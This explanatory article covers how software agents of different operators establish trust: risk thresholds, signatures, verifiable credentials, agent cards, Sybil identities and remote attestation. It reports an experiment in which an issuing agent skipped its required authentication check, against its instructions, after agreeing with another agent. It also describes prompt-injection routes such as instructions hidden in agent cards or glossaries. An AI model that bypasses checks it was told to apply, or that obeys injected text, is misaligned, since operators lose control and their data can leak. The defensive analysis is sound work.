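# Trust between autonomous agents without a central authority

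## When an agent must decide whether to deal with a stranger

A software agent is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning an action, taking it and observing the outcome. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Agents of different operators can meet on the open internet as strangers, and each must decide whether to exchange messages, data or money with the other. Inside one company this decision is fairly easy, because a single operator knows every agent. Between companies, somebody could in principle compile a single list of trustworthy agents for everyone to use. Trust between autonomous agents without a central authority concerns what agents can do when no such list exists, or when nobody can make them follow it.

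Suppose firm X needs a confidential contract translated. Its agent A finds agent B, run by firm Y, which nobody at X has dealt with before. B is A's counterparty, the other agent in a possible exchange. If B is honest, X gains €2,000 after paying the fee. If B leaks the contract, X loses €50,000. If A turns the offer down, X gains and loses nothing.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B is honest. Dealing with B is then worth 2*p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average. That is above zero only when 52*p* is greater than 50, so when *p* is above 50/52, or about 0.96. The same steps with other stakes give the general rule:

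deal if *p* > loss / (gain + loss)

The rule predates software agents. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet that is worth placing if the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed the loss divided by the gain. A therefore needs odds of 25 to 1 that B is honest. The rule assumes no aversion to risk, so if a loss of 50 would bankrupt firm X, A should require a probability above 0.96. The rule also requires knowing the probability, the loss and the gain, and Coleman observed that the probability is often the least known of the three.

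The translation case has a real precedent. In September 2017 the Norwegian news agency NRK reported that anyone online could read contracts, workforce reduction plans and dismissal letters of the state oil company Statoil, because employees had pasted them into the free service Translate.com. Translate.com had made texts public so that volunteers could improve the translations, and it pointed to a homepage notice that had told users this. In Quartz's *If you value your privacy, be careful with online translation tools*, Translate.com's vice president of sales apologised and advised users to remove identifying details from whatever they submit. The leak did not require anyone at Translate.com to be dishonest. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) distinguishes security work, which is about whether an agent is compromised, from research on trust,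 which is about whether an uncompromised agent is competent and worth relying on. In the translation example, "honest" has to mean uncompromised, competent and worth relying on.

Statoil's employees picked the service themselves. Agents that make such choices are still uncommon. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups on behalf of Australia's industry department. They found that companies mostly used their agents internally or gave the outward-facing ones narrow tasks and strict limits. Consumers' agents are starting to use companies' services as customers. Markets in which agents trade freely with one another are still only a projection. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine one robot paying another to run an errand nearby, while the second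 robot buys information from a third agent to judge whether the price is fair.

### Capping the loss, or paying for a check

Removing identifying details reduces what A can lose without changing how trustworthy B is. If A blacks out names and prices so that a leak would lose it at most 5, the threshold for *p* drops from 0.96 to 5/7, about 0.71. If the loss is capped at 2, A can deal whenever *p* is above 0.5. The same rule gives the most that A should risk at a given *p*, which is the gain multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), or 18 when *p* = 0.9.

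A cap can also reduce the gain. If the blacked-out contract comes back half as useful, the gain falls to 1 and the probability A needs rises again, to 5/6. Cutting the contract into ten equal pieces and sending only one leaves the odds A needs at 25 to 1, because gain and loss shrink together. A cap helps when it shrinks the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. Reid and colleagues suggest that operators write such limits into a policy: which counterparties an agent may deal with, for how much, after what checks, and when it should withdraw.

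Where A cannot cap the loss, it can try to learn more about B, and it can use the rule to calculate what that information is worth. At *p* = 0.9, A should decline, for a result of zero. A check that revealed for certain whether B is honest would let A deal in the nine cases out of ten where B is honest. That is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, so Firm X should pay up to 1.8 for the check. At *p* = 0.98, A would deal even without the check, so the check is worth only the average loss it avoids, 0.02 × 50 = 1. Real checks are worth less than these amounts because their results are not certain.

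*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how language models handle this trade-off in a game where four agents each know one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of six models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than versions with no memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely cut back. It did worst in every scenario where the teammate sometimes failed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for nobody volunteering.

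Reid and colleagues, by contrast, advise treating any counterparty in an open environment as possibly hostile, however cooperative it looks. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because Chen's game penalizes delay, whereas A loses nothing by refusing B. If firm X had a filing deadline tonight, A would lose something by refusing, and its position would be closer to that of Chen's players.

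### Keys, signatures and hashes

Before A can check anything about B, it must be able to tell that a message came from B. Software does this with a pair of mathematically linked numbers. Firm Y generates both, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). B uses the private key to compute a digital signature, a short string that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one that passes. If someone alters even one character of the message, the check fails. A can rule out a replay of an old message by sending a new random number for B to sign.

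A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. B could sign the hash of the contract together with a promise to delete the text within a day. Firm X would then hold a receipt that Y could hardly disown and that would not reveal the contract.

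A valid signature shows only that whoever holds a particular key signed a particular text. The text may be false, and the holder may not be firm Y. Creating a new key pair also takes almost no effort, so a key alone gives A no track record to judge. To connect the key to firm Y, A must rely on Y's word through a channel it already trusts, or on a third party whose key it already has. Any chain of such checks ends in a root of trust, which is a key or party that A trusts without further checks. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* points out that certificate authorities fill this role on the web.

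### What A can ask about B

People use "trust" and "reputation" almost interchangeably. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposed framework for handing tasks to agents, keep them apart. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. In the example, the figure of 0.96 belongs to A and to this contract, while B's record is the same for everyone who looks it up. Say the record supports a *p* of 0.93. A should keep the contract to itself. A restaurant's agent that wants a menu translated, and would gain 2 from the job and lose 1 from a leak, needs only 0.33 and should go ahead. Neither agent has misjudged B. (Tomašev and colleagues also describe trust as a degree of belief in the other agent, which corresponds to *p* and not to the bar, so the word needs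 watching even in their framework.)

To estimate *p*, A can begin by asking who vouches for B. Firm Y might present a credential, a statement about B signed by an issuer, which anyone with the issuer's public key can check. In Coleman's account of go-betweens, an adviser who recommends the wrong person loses only credibility, whereas a guarantor pays, and an issuer who only signs a credential is an adviser. If the issuer also promised to cover 40 of X's 50, the loss would fall to 10 and the bar to 0.83, even if A had learned nothing new about B. An issuer can also vouch for B's authority to act at all. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar asks for verifiable identity, limits set by a human, and a way to withdraw permission. He heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, so he has an interest in promoting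 such standards.

Next, A needs to know what B is running, because Firm Y may have recently swapped the model behind B, or an intruder may have altered it. Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of what software a machine is running. In a simple version, the hardware signs a hash of the loaded program, and A compares it with the hash of a program it has reason to accept.

A and B may also follow different rules without either lying. Translate.com had announced how it handled texts, but Statoil's employees acted as if it handled them differently. Two agents can exchange messages without error and still differ on how long a translator may keep a document.

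The agent can also consider B's past conduct. A reputation record stores reports on earlier dealings, and it is useful to the extent that the reports are genuine and complete. It is especially likely to miss leaks, because the victim may not notice them. Translate.com said the Statoil texts were about two years old when NRK found them.

Even when B has no track record, what it would lose by cheating matters. Suppose a rival would pay firm Y 10 to leak the contract, and one leak in five is discovered. Leaking is then profitable on average unless the penalty for being caught, including any forfeited deposit, damages and lost business, exceeds 10/0.2 = 50. If only one leak in ten is discovered, the penalty has to exceed 100.

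### Six grounds of trust

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared the designs of several protocols for agents and sorted the grounds on which one agent may rely on another into six. Applied to A and B, they look like this:

| Ground | What A relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, such as an auditor's statement on Y's handling of documents | The issuer may be careless, and B may have changed since |
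| Claim | B's own description of its skills and policies | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what B did, or attestation of its software | It covers only what the parties specified, and it can be costly |
| Stake | A deposit that firm Y forfeits if B misbehaves | Someone must detect the leak, and the deposit may be too small |
| Reputation | Reports from B's earlier customers | Reports can be false, and B may behave well until a valuable document arrives |
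| Constraint | Limits on what B can do, such as a sealed environment with no way to send text out | The seal may fail, and B may work less well inside it |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust suffices, because each fails where another can help. A credential can get a newcomer accepted, but it is slow to reflect the agent's conduct. A stake deters misconduct only if somebody can establish fault, which proofs and logs make easier. Even a perfect proof guarantees only integrity, since an agent can prove that it faithfully carried out a harmful policy. If an agent uses a language model, a hostile message can redirect it in the middle of a job despite an excellent record, and then only constraints on what it can do limit the damage. Hu and Rong therefore recommend matching the evidence to the possible harm, in four tiers. Self-description and available credentials are enough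 for reading public data. Consequential actions require proof, tight limits and a stake sized to the worst loss, and there reputation may rank candidates but never replace proof. This recommendation rests on design arguments rather than experiments, and it suits some harms better than others. For example, no signature can show that B kept no copy of the contract, though attestation of a sealed environment comes closer.

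Combining evidence helps most when the pieces are independent. Six grounds that all depend on firm Y's word are worth about as much as one. Suppose A starts at *p* = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and needs 25 to 1 to deal. If an honest B is twice as likely as a leaking B to produce a piece of evidence, that evidence doubles the odds to 18 to 1, which is too low. A second, independent piece of the same strength raises them to 36 to 1, which is enough. But if one marketplace supplied both the credential and the glowing reviews, the second piece adds little and the odds stay near 18 to 1.

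### Three meanings of "no central authority"

Nottingham defines centralisation as one entity or a small group having exclusive power to observe, capture, control or extract rent from the use of an internet function. For A, having no such entity or group can mean three things.

There may be no issuer whose signature A recognises that has made any statement about B. A can then only rely on B's claims and any reports it can find, and cap its own loss. Open environments are close to this today. Reid and colleagues found that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that there is no widely trusted issuer to make the credentials meaningful.

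There may instead be many issuers, with each agent choosing which to believe. Suppose firm Y shows a credential from a translators' association. Agent A accepts it because firm X has put the association's key on its list, while an agent of firm Z rejects it. Each decision still rests on an authority, but the relying party chose that authority. If most firms copy the same three issuers onto their lists, those three become central even though nobody ordered it. Nottingham warns more generally that efforts to decentralise often just move the centralisation elsewhere.

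Agents may also share rules without a common enforcer, as in a federation, which is a group of independently run members with shared rules but no common owner. Email works roughly this way, since anyone may run a mail server that follows the common protocol. Suppose firms X and Y belong to a federation that forbids leaks, and Y's agent B leaks. Nobody can fine Y or switch B off, but every other member can decide for itself whether to go on dealing with Y. Some members have more power than others when they refuse to deal. Nottingham observes that when a large email provider refuses a small one's mail, the small one suffers badly and has little recourse.

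Reid and colleagues instead divide the field by how much governance the agents share. Their "federated" tier is broader than a federation without an enforcer, because it includes platforms whose operator may well be able to expel a member. Their "open" tier includes both settings with no issuers and settings with many to choose from.

Real arrangements can also mix the three. A federation may have no enforcer but let one body sign every membership credential, which gives that body control over who gets in. If it also withdraws credentials from members that leak, it becomes an enforcer.

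## Identity and signed credentials

B describes itself as operated by firm Y. Agent A can test that description in a fixed order, by fetching B's card, verifying its signature, making B prove that it holds the right key, checking each of B's credentials, and then checking what Y has authorised B to do. These checks establish only who B is and who has vouched for it, so B can pass all of them and still leak the contract.

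### Fetching and verifying the card

The Agentic AI Foundation defines an agent card as a file that gives an agent's identity, abilities and address, and the login method it expects from callers. The card is part of the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, a common format in which agents built on different software exchange messages and tasks. The calling agent downloads the card from a standard location on the other agent's web domain, then names the protocol version in a header of each request. If it does not know the domain, it has to search a catalogue, and A2A 1.0 does not prescribe one.

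The security firm Palo Alto Networks has described two attacks on agent cards, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work. In context poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, and the client's language model reads them.

A signature on the card can expose shadowing, but A first has to put the card in canonical form. Cards use JSON, a text format of names and values, which allows many spellings of the same content. These two lines mean the same to a program but have different hashes:

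`{"skill": "translation", "name": "B"}`

`{"name":"B","skill":"translation"}`

A therefore sets aside the signature, sorts the names, and strips the spaces, following a published procedure. The result is exactly the string that the card's publisher signed, so A can check the signature against it.

The check is reliable only if A uses a key it has reason to trust. The signature's header names a key and can give an address from which to fetch it. If A fetches the key from that address, an attacker can pass the check by signing a forged card with his own key and putting his own address in the header. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent-building framework, describes the signature as tying the card to a key the client already trusts. Signing is also optional in A2A 1.0, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post by the software vendor API7. If A accepts unsigned cards,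 an attacker can delete the signature. A valid signature also doesn't prevent context poisoning by whoever signed the card.

### Making B prove that it holds the key

Anyone can copy a signed card and serve it from another machine, so A sends B a fresh random number, which B signs with its private key. A go-between could still pass the number to the real B and return B's signature to A. To prevent this, B should sign the number together with details of the connection on which it arrived, because A's connection to the go-between differs from the go-between's connection to B.

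*Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for NIST, the US standards institute, warns that operators give agents long-lived API keys and bearer tokens. These are secret strings that let anyone who presents them use a service, and they are often left unprotected in log and configuration files.

To check B's answer, A needs B's public key. One way to find it is through a decentralised identifier (DID), a format that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted in 2022. Firm Y generates a key pair for B and creates an identifier such as `did:example:b-4711` without asking anyone's permission. A uses the identifier to look up a DID document, which contains B's public keys and the addresses where B can be reached. Operators typically keep these documents on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties hold in identical copies, though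 some use ordinary web servers. Y can later replace the key in the document without changing the identifier, so B keeps its credentials.

### Checking each credential

The W3C's format for a signed credential is the verifiable credential, whose current version dates from 2025. An issuer signs a claim about a DID and gives the result to B. B stores it and shows it to counterparties inside a wrapper that B signs itself. A can verify both signatures without contacting the issuer. Suppose B presents a credential from a translators' association:

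| Part of the credential | Example | What A checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The association's DID | Is the association on firm X's list? |
| Subject | `did:example:b-4711` | Is this the identifier whose key answered the challenge? |
| Claim | Passed a confidentiality test | Does the claim bear on this job? |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Has the date passed? |
| Status | Entry 20,418 in the association's revocation list | Has the association withdrawn the credential? |
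| Signature | A string computed by the association | Does it verify with the association's public key? |

Revocation is awkward because an agent checking a credential has to learn about something that happened after the issuer signed it. In one common method, the issuer publishes a long list of bits, and each credential states the position of the bit that shows whether it has been revoked. The agent downloads the whole list, so the issuer does not find out which credential the agent is checking. If the issuer updates the list once a day and the agent keeps its copy for a day, the agent may accept a revoked credential for almost two days.

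Short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) recommends credentials that last hours or days instead of months or years. However, an agent with an eight-hour credential must renew it about 1,100 times a year, and if the issuer goes offline for a day, the credential expires and the agent cannot work. Short lifetimes are safer, but they make the agent depend on its issuer almost continuously, which fits poorly with the aim of doing without a central authority.

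### Checking what the operator has authorised

Suppose firm Y has signed a statement that its agent B may accept jobs with a liability of up to €10,000. Firm X stands to lose €50,000 if its contract leaks, so B has no authority to accept the job, whatever B's card offers. If X's agent A gave B the job anyway, Y could later disown the deal. King and colleagues require credentials to name both the agent and the party it acts for, so that A can apply rules to each.

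B may also pass part of the job to a third agent, C, which specialises in legal terms. B should not be able to give C more authority than B has. A, or B on A's behalf, then has to check every link from Y to B to C and reject the chain if any link grants more than the one before it. A2A 1.0 lets an agent interrupt a task to request a credential or a human's approval. Ghumare points out that the interruption grants nothing, and that approval for one step does not cover later messages. Credentials should be sent outside the chain of agents, because otherwise every agent in it could read them.

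"B" could refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers have often blurred the two. If firm Y runs 200 copies of B under one identifier, A cannot tell which copy leaked. If each copy has its own identifier, the association's test of one copy is evidence about the others only if they run the same software.

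### What happened when the language model ran the checks

Either ordinary program code or the agent's language model can carry out these steps. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype at the Technical University of Berlin in which the model carried them out. It had two security domains with two agents each, and the agent software was LangChain in one domain and AutoGen in the other. A new agent started with a basic credential that identified it as an agent and little more. It showed this to the issuing agent in its own domain, received a more detailed credential, and used that to introduce itself over A2A to an agent in the other domain.

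Separate tools computed and verified the signatures. The model followed written instructions to decide what to send and when to call each tool. The design put the model in charge partly because credentials may contain free text, which only a model can interpret. Free text means the domains don't have to agree on a common vocabulary, but it also creates another route for context poisoning if an issuer signs wording that the agent supplied.

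The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions, running the procedure for authenticating and obtaining a credential 100 times per model in each domain and the introduction across domains ten times per model. GPT-4.1 nearly always succeeded in the AutoGen domain and across domains, but its completion rate was low in the LangChain domain, even though the instructions were almost the same. Agents forgot data they had already received, waited indefinitely for a message, or disagreed about which step they had reached. Several times a model misspelled a field or otherwise garbled a credential while copying it, so the signature could no longer be verified.

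A garbled credential stops the deal, so these failures wasted time but gave nothing away. In one more serious failure, an agent did not authenticate itself, both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough, and the issuing agent handed over the credential against its instructions. This happened once in at least 840 runs, but the team was testing agents that meant to cooperate. A real attacker would keep trying to talk the issuing agent out of the check until it succeeded.

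The completion rates come from models that were already old by late 2026, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the rates depend heavily on this implementation. The team plans to use ordinary code to pass the credentials around and leave the model to decide when to start a dialogue, what to disclose and how to read free-text claims. That seems the right division whatever the model, because persuasion has no effect on code that stops at an invalid signature. It would also save time, because ledger lookups and the tools together took under 1 per cent of the total and the model accounted for most of the rest.

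### A stolen key

A thief who copies B's private key can pass every check described so far. Suppose A is 97 per cent sure that the real B is honest, just above the threshold of 0.96. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a thief is answering in B's place, A's probability of dealing with an honest B drops to 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95, and A should decline.

Short-lived credentials help only if a thief cannot renew them, but a thief who holds the key often can. In the Berlin design, whoever holds B's key may also update B's DID document, so a thief could replace the key and lock out firm Y. Y can guard against this by reserving these updates for a separate key that it keeps offline, or by storing B's key in hardware that never releases it.

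Losing an issuer's key is much worse, since the thief can then create credentials for agents that do not exist. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge access tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

### An honest issuer with a poor test

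Suppose nobody has stolen anything and the translators' association is honest, but its test is weak. The association sends an agent some dummy contracts and searches the web for them a week later. Honest agents pass 95 per cent of the time, and leaky agents pass 80 per cent because most leaks never reach the open web. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If A starts from odds of 9 to 1, a pass raises them to about 10.7 to 1, far below the 25 to 1 that A needs.

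A better test, which only 10 per cent of leaky agents pass, would raise the odds to 85 to 1. The credentials from the two tests look alike, and both signatures verify. The credential justifies the deal only if no more than about a third of leaky agents pass the test, and A can learn the actual pass rate only from the issuer or from somebody who has studied the test. The issuer could put the pass rates into the credential, but it would first have to find out how often leaky agents pass.

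### An issuer that A has never heard of

B might instead show a valid credential from an institute A doesn't know. The institute's DID leads to a public key, and the signature verifies. This proves that whoever created the institute's identifier signed the claim, but Firm Y could have created that identifier that morning.

A could ask who vouches for the institute, but the answer helps only if it leads to an issuer that A already accepts. Somebody has to choose that issuer in advance, so A still needs a list of accepted issuers. Browsers ship with such a list for web certificates.

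Agents that use decentralised identifiers still need roots of trust. King and colleagues call these trust anchors and require every trust domain to define its own. In the Berlin prototype, the agents relied on the other domain's issuer and on the ledger, which the Province of British Columbia ran. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open how to pick trustworthy issuers, but they suggest adapting the EU's eIDAS regulation. Under eIDAS, authorities monitor issuers and publish lists of those they trust. The regulation covers people and legal entities, but not agents.

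The identifiers do change who can keep a list of trusted issuers. Firm X can draw up its own and drop an issuer overnight. But if 1,000 firms each had to judge 50 issuers, that would take 50,000 judgements, so most firms have a strong reason to copy somebody else's list.

### One party, many identities

Since agents can create identifiers without permission, one party can secretly control many identities, which are called Sybil identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that a system of strangers cannot rule them out without a logically central authority or unrealistic assumptions.

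Douceur assumed that parties know each other only through messages and that creating an identity is free. If no authority vouches for identities, an agent can test new ones itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

Agent A can test identities itself by setting each one a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth. An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant that A wants to admit can pass as *ρ* participants, rounded down. For example, a data centre with the power of 10,000 small machines can pass as 10,000 agents. This limit holds only if A tests all the identities at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same machines for any number of identities, one after another.

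Suppose A instead accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. An attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. To prevent this, all participants would need to have roughly equal resources and coordinate their tests, which Douceur considered impractical in a large system.

The argument is about whether identities are distinct, not whether they are honest. In a single deal with B, A may not care that B's operator, Y, runs 999 other agents. It matters when A counts each agent separately, for instance when adding up recommendations or votes, or giving every newcomer a free trial. Ledgers do not help with this. The registries of ERC-8004, a proposal for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, can show that two entries are different but not that they have different owners.

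The usual defences discourage Sybil identities but don't prevent them. One is to require a fee or a computing puzzle for each new identity. If an attacker earns €30 from each fake identity through free trials, a €31 fee removes the profit. But honest newcomers must pay the fee too, and an attacker who could swing a vote worth €100,000 with 1,000 identities would still pay €31,000 to do so. Puzzles also waste electricity and favour whoever owns the most hardware.

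Another approach is proof of personhood, which gives each human one credential, for example after an iris scan or a check of identity papers. Wealthy people then can't buy extra identities, unless others rent out their credentials. The scheme still needs an issuer that everyone accepts to make sure nobody enrols twice, and it shuts out people who lack papers or refuse a scan. One person may also legitimately run many agents, so A would have to count the people behind the agents.

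*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related approach, which ties each agent to an accountable human through a signed, time-limited delegation. It assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. The humans can log in with existing accounts or simple DIDs. Since one person can open many of either, the delegation limits Sybil identities only if somebody also checks that different accounts or DIDs belong to different people.

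Deposits burden honest newcomers less because they are refunded, but this can also make them cheap for attackers. A deposit of €1,000 for each of 1,000 identities ties up €1 million. At 5 per cent interest, that costs €50,000 a year, but less than €1,000 if the attacker can withdraw after a week. Deposits therefore need long lock-up periods or a reliable way of catching attackers, and someone has to judge who forfeits. Large firms can still afford more identities than small ones.

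### Where the standards stood at the end of 2026

The basic tools for identity and signed credentials are mature, but the rules for applying them to agents are mostly drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's protocols, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly publishes guidance on how to use such standards.

| Work | Status at the end of 2026 |
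|---|---|
| W3C decentralised identifiers 1.0 and verifiable credentials 2.0 | Adopted, for any kind of subject |
| X.509 certificates; OAuth 2.0 for granting access; DPoP, which ties a token to a key | Adopted, and not specific to agents |
| A2A 1.0, including signed cards | Released by an industry project |
| NIST guidelines on protecting tokens (IR 8587) | Final since September, for federal agencies and cloud providers |
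| IETF work on software identities (WIMSE) and on carrying authority along a chain (Transaction Tokens) | In development |
| Framework by King and colleagues | A draft by individuals |
| NIST project on agent identity | Collecting comments |

King and colleagues' document carries the IETF's standard warning that drafts should be cited only as work in progress, and its first version expired on 16 September. Flanagan reports that at the IETF's San Francisco meeting late in the year, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on what an identifier should refer to. There was also an exploratory session on tracing what agents do on behalf of others.

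NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) opened its project on agent identity in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper made up largely of questions, which drew around 650 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Galluzzo saying that standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins such work. He added that most respondents wanted to extend existing standards, while a smaller group wanted new ones.

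NIST (2026) completed its token guidelines on 15 September, but they deal with tokens in general. Guidance on agents followed on 27 October, when Booth (2026) and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In the summary of Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity of its own that leads back to whoever launched it, minimal and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but in mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires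 federal agencies to use for AI.)

### The objection to permanent identifiers

NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes. King and colleagues want identifiers that stay the same when keys change. Such identifiers make it easier to hold an operator responsible, but also easier to track the person the agent serves.

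Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Airline websites have long been able to record a visit, but an agent's requests can also reveal its purpose and constraints, and a permanent identifier would let different services combine what they know. The Berlin design keeps names out of DID documents, but this does not prevent the problem because the identifier itself links the visits. Flanagan also argues that a service can often check that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it.

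An agent could use a new identifier for every counterparty. Services could then not link its visits by identifier, but it could not carry a good record from one service to another, and a dishonest operator could escape a bad one. Some cryptographic credentials offer a compromise by letting the holder derive exactly one pseudonym for each service. Each service can recognise a returning holder, but two services cannot match their pseudonyms. A holder with one credential also cannot use two pseudonyms at the same service. A second credential would make that possible, so the services must still agree to trust an issuer to give nobody more than one.

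## Remote attestation of what an agent is running

A credential describes B as it was when the issuer tested it. Firm Y may have replaced B's language model since then, and B would still hold the same key and pass the same checks. Remote attestation can close this gap because the signed evidence comes from the machine running B.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the IETF's architecture for this and divide the work among three roles. The attester is the machine that runs B. The relying party is A, which has to decide whether to deal. The verifier appraises the evidence, and A can either do this itself or leave it to a service it trusts. The check runs as follows:

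1. As B's machine starts, it hashes its software layer by layer. Code fixed in the hardware hashes the boot program before starting it, the boot program does the same for the operating system, and the operating system can do the same for B. Engineers call the resulting hashes a measurement.
2. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the number together, with a private key that stays inside the chip. The chip's maker has signed a certificate for the matching public key.
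4. The verifier checks both signatures and the number, then compares the measurement with a list of known values.
5. A receives the verdict and applies its own policy. It might accept B's software for menus and refuse it for contracts.

The signed evidence should also include the key that B uses on its connection to A. Otherwise Y could run approved software on one machine, collect the evidence there, and serve A from another machine. The random number proves only that the chip signed recently, and the measurement may date from start-up. If B's machine started three weeks ago and an intruder altered B in memory yesterday, the old measurement still matches. A's rejection policy determines how old a measurement may be.

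Somebody also has to supply the list of known values. If the list comes from firm Y, a match shows only that B runs what Y says it runs. A needs values from someone who has examined the software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of hidden model swaps, concludes that this requires open-source components and a way to distribute model hashes.

The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. B can send it directly and then show the signed verdict to many counterparties, like a passport, though the verdict ages between uses. Alternatively, B can give the evidence to A, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer might order a background check. The verdict can then be fresh every time, but the verifier may learn who is dealing with whom.

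### Mutual attestation in InterSAGE

B may also want to check A, for instance before accepting a document that could contain hostile instructions. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a procedure called mutual attestation. Each agent has an identity card that ties it to its developer, code, operator and setting. A body called the Global Agent Registry signs the cards. A separate component, the kernel, keeps the agent's private key away from the agent's own program, so an attacker who hijacks the language model cannot copy the key.

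A's kernel checks both cards with the registry. It then signs a fresh random number and sends it to B's kernel, which verifies the signature and sends back a signed number of its own. The kernels limit the session to permissions that appear on both cards, and B's policy can narrow them further. If A's card allows reading documents and making payments, and B's allows reading documents and searching the web, the session allows only reading documents.

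There are three modes. If both agents run on the same machine, one kernel serves both and no messages cross the network. In the remote mode, a mediator called the Trusted Attestation Service relays the numbers, caches the registry's responses and issues the session tokens. In the direct mode, each kernel checks the other without a mediator, which is slower because each has to query the registry separately. All three modes need the registry, which Zou and colleagues compare to a certificate authority. They say that its compromise would be catastrophic and suggest that several registries could federate, or that a ledger could back the registry, but leave the details to later work.

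Despite the name, this exchange is not attestation in the sense of RFC 9334, because nothing in it measures what B is running now. The registry compares the code's hash with the card only once, when it issues the card. If firm Y later changes B's code and the kernel keeps signing, A will not detect the change. Operators can add trusted hardware, but the protocol does not require it.

The steps as written also don't ensure that a reply is fresh. Each InterSAGE kernel signs a random number it chose itself, whereas in RFC 9334 the party doing the checking chooses the number. B's reply therefore doesn't depend on A's challenge, and someone who recorded it could replay it to another agent that had never seen it. Zou and colleagues argue that single-use numbers with a 60-second lifetime rule out replays, but the signature covers neither the time nor the recipient. The session's shared secret is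 a hash of the values the kernels sent each other, so anyone who can read the connection can compute it too. The paper presents an architecture and defers formal proofs, attack tests and benchmarks. A later specification could fix both weaknesses by having each side sign the other's number and by using a standard key-agreement method.

### From approved software to good behaviour

Suppose A has fresh evidence of what B is running, and the measurement matches a list of approved software that A trusts. A can conclude from this that B will behave well only if four things are true: the measurement is genuine; it covers the model's weights, prompt and tools; approved software behaves well on new input; and nothing outside the software steers B.

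Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge the measurement by signing any hash that A would accept. Attacks published in 2025 showed that this is a practical concern.

Gaps in what the measurement covers are harder to notice. B's prompt may sit in a settings file that Y edits every day. If the machine does not hash that file, Y can add "keep a copy of every contract" without changing the measurement. B may also call tools on other companies' servers, which evidence about B's machine does not cover. Birkholz and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a verifier must appraise evidence from every module of a large router before it can judge the whole. A verifier judging an agent with six outside tools would likewise need evidence from six more machines.

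Even with a complete measurement and no attacker, an agent can mishandle input that its reviewers never tried. For example, a contract might contain an obscure Latin phrase, and B might paste the entire confidential clause into a search engine to find out what it means. Attestation cannot improve a poor test, but it helps a little because it can show A that B is running the same software the translators' association tested, so the association's pass rates apply to B's copy.

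Steering an agent from outside, without changing its software, is a separate problem. A glossary that B consults might contain a hidden instruction to post the text online, or a technician at firm Y might send B commands through a maintenance channel. Zou and colleagues do not intend their protocol to prevent the hidden instruction. If it makes an agent misuse permissions it legitimately holds, they count that as a failure of the language model.

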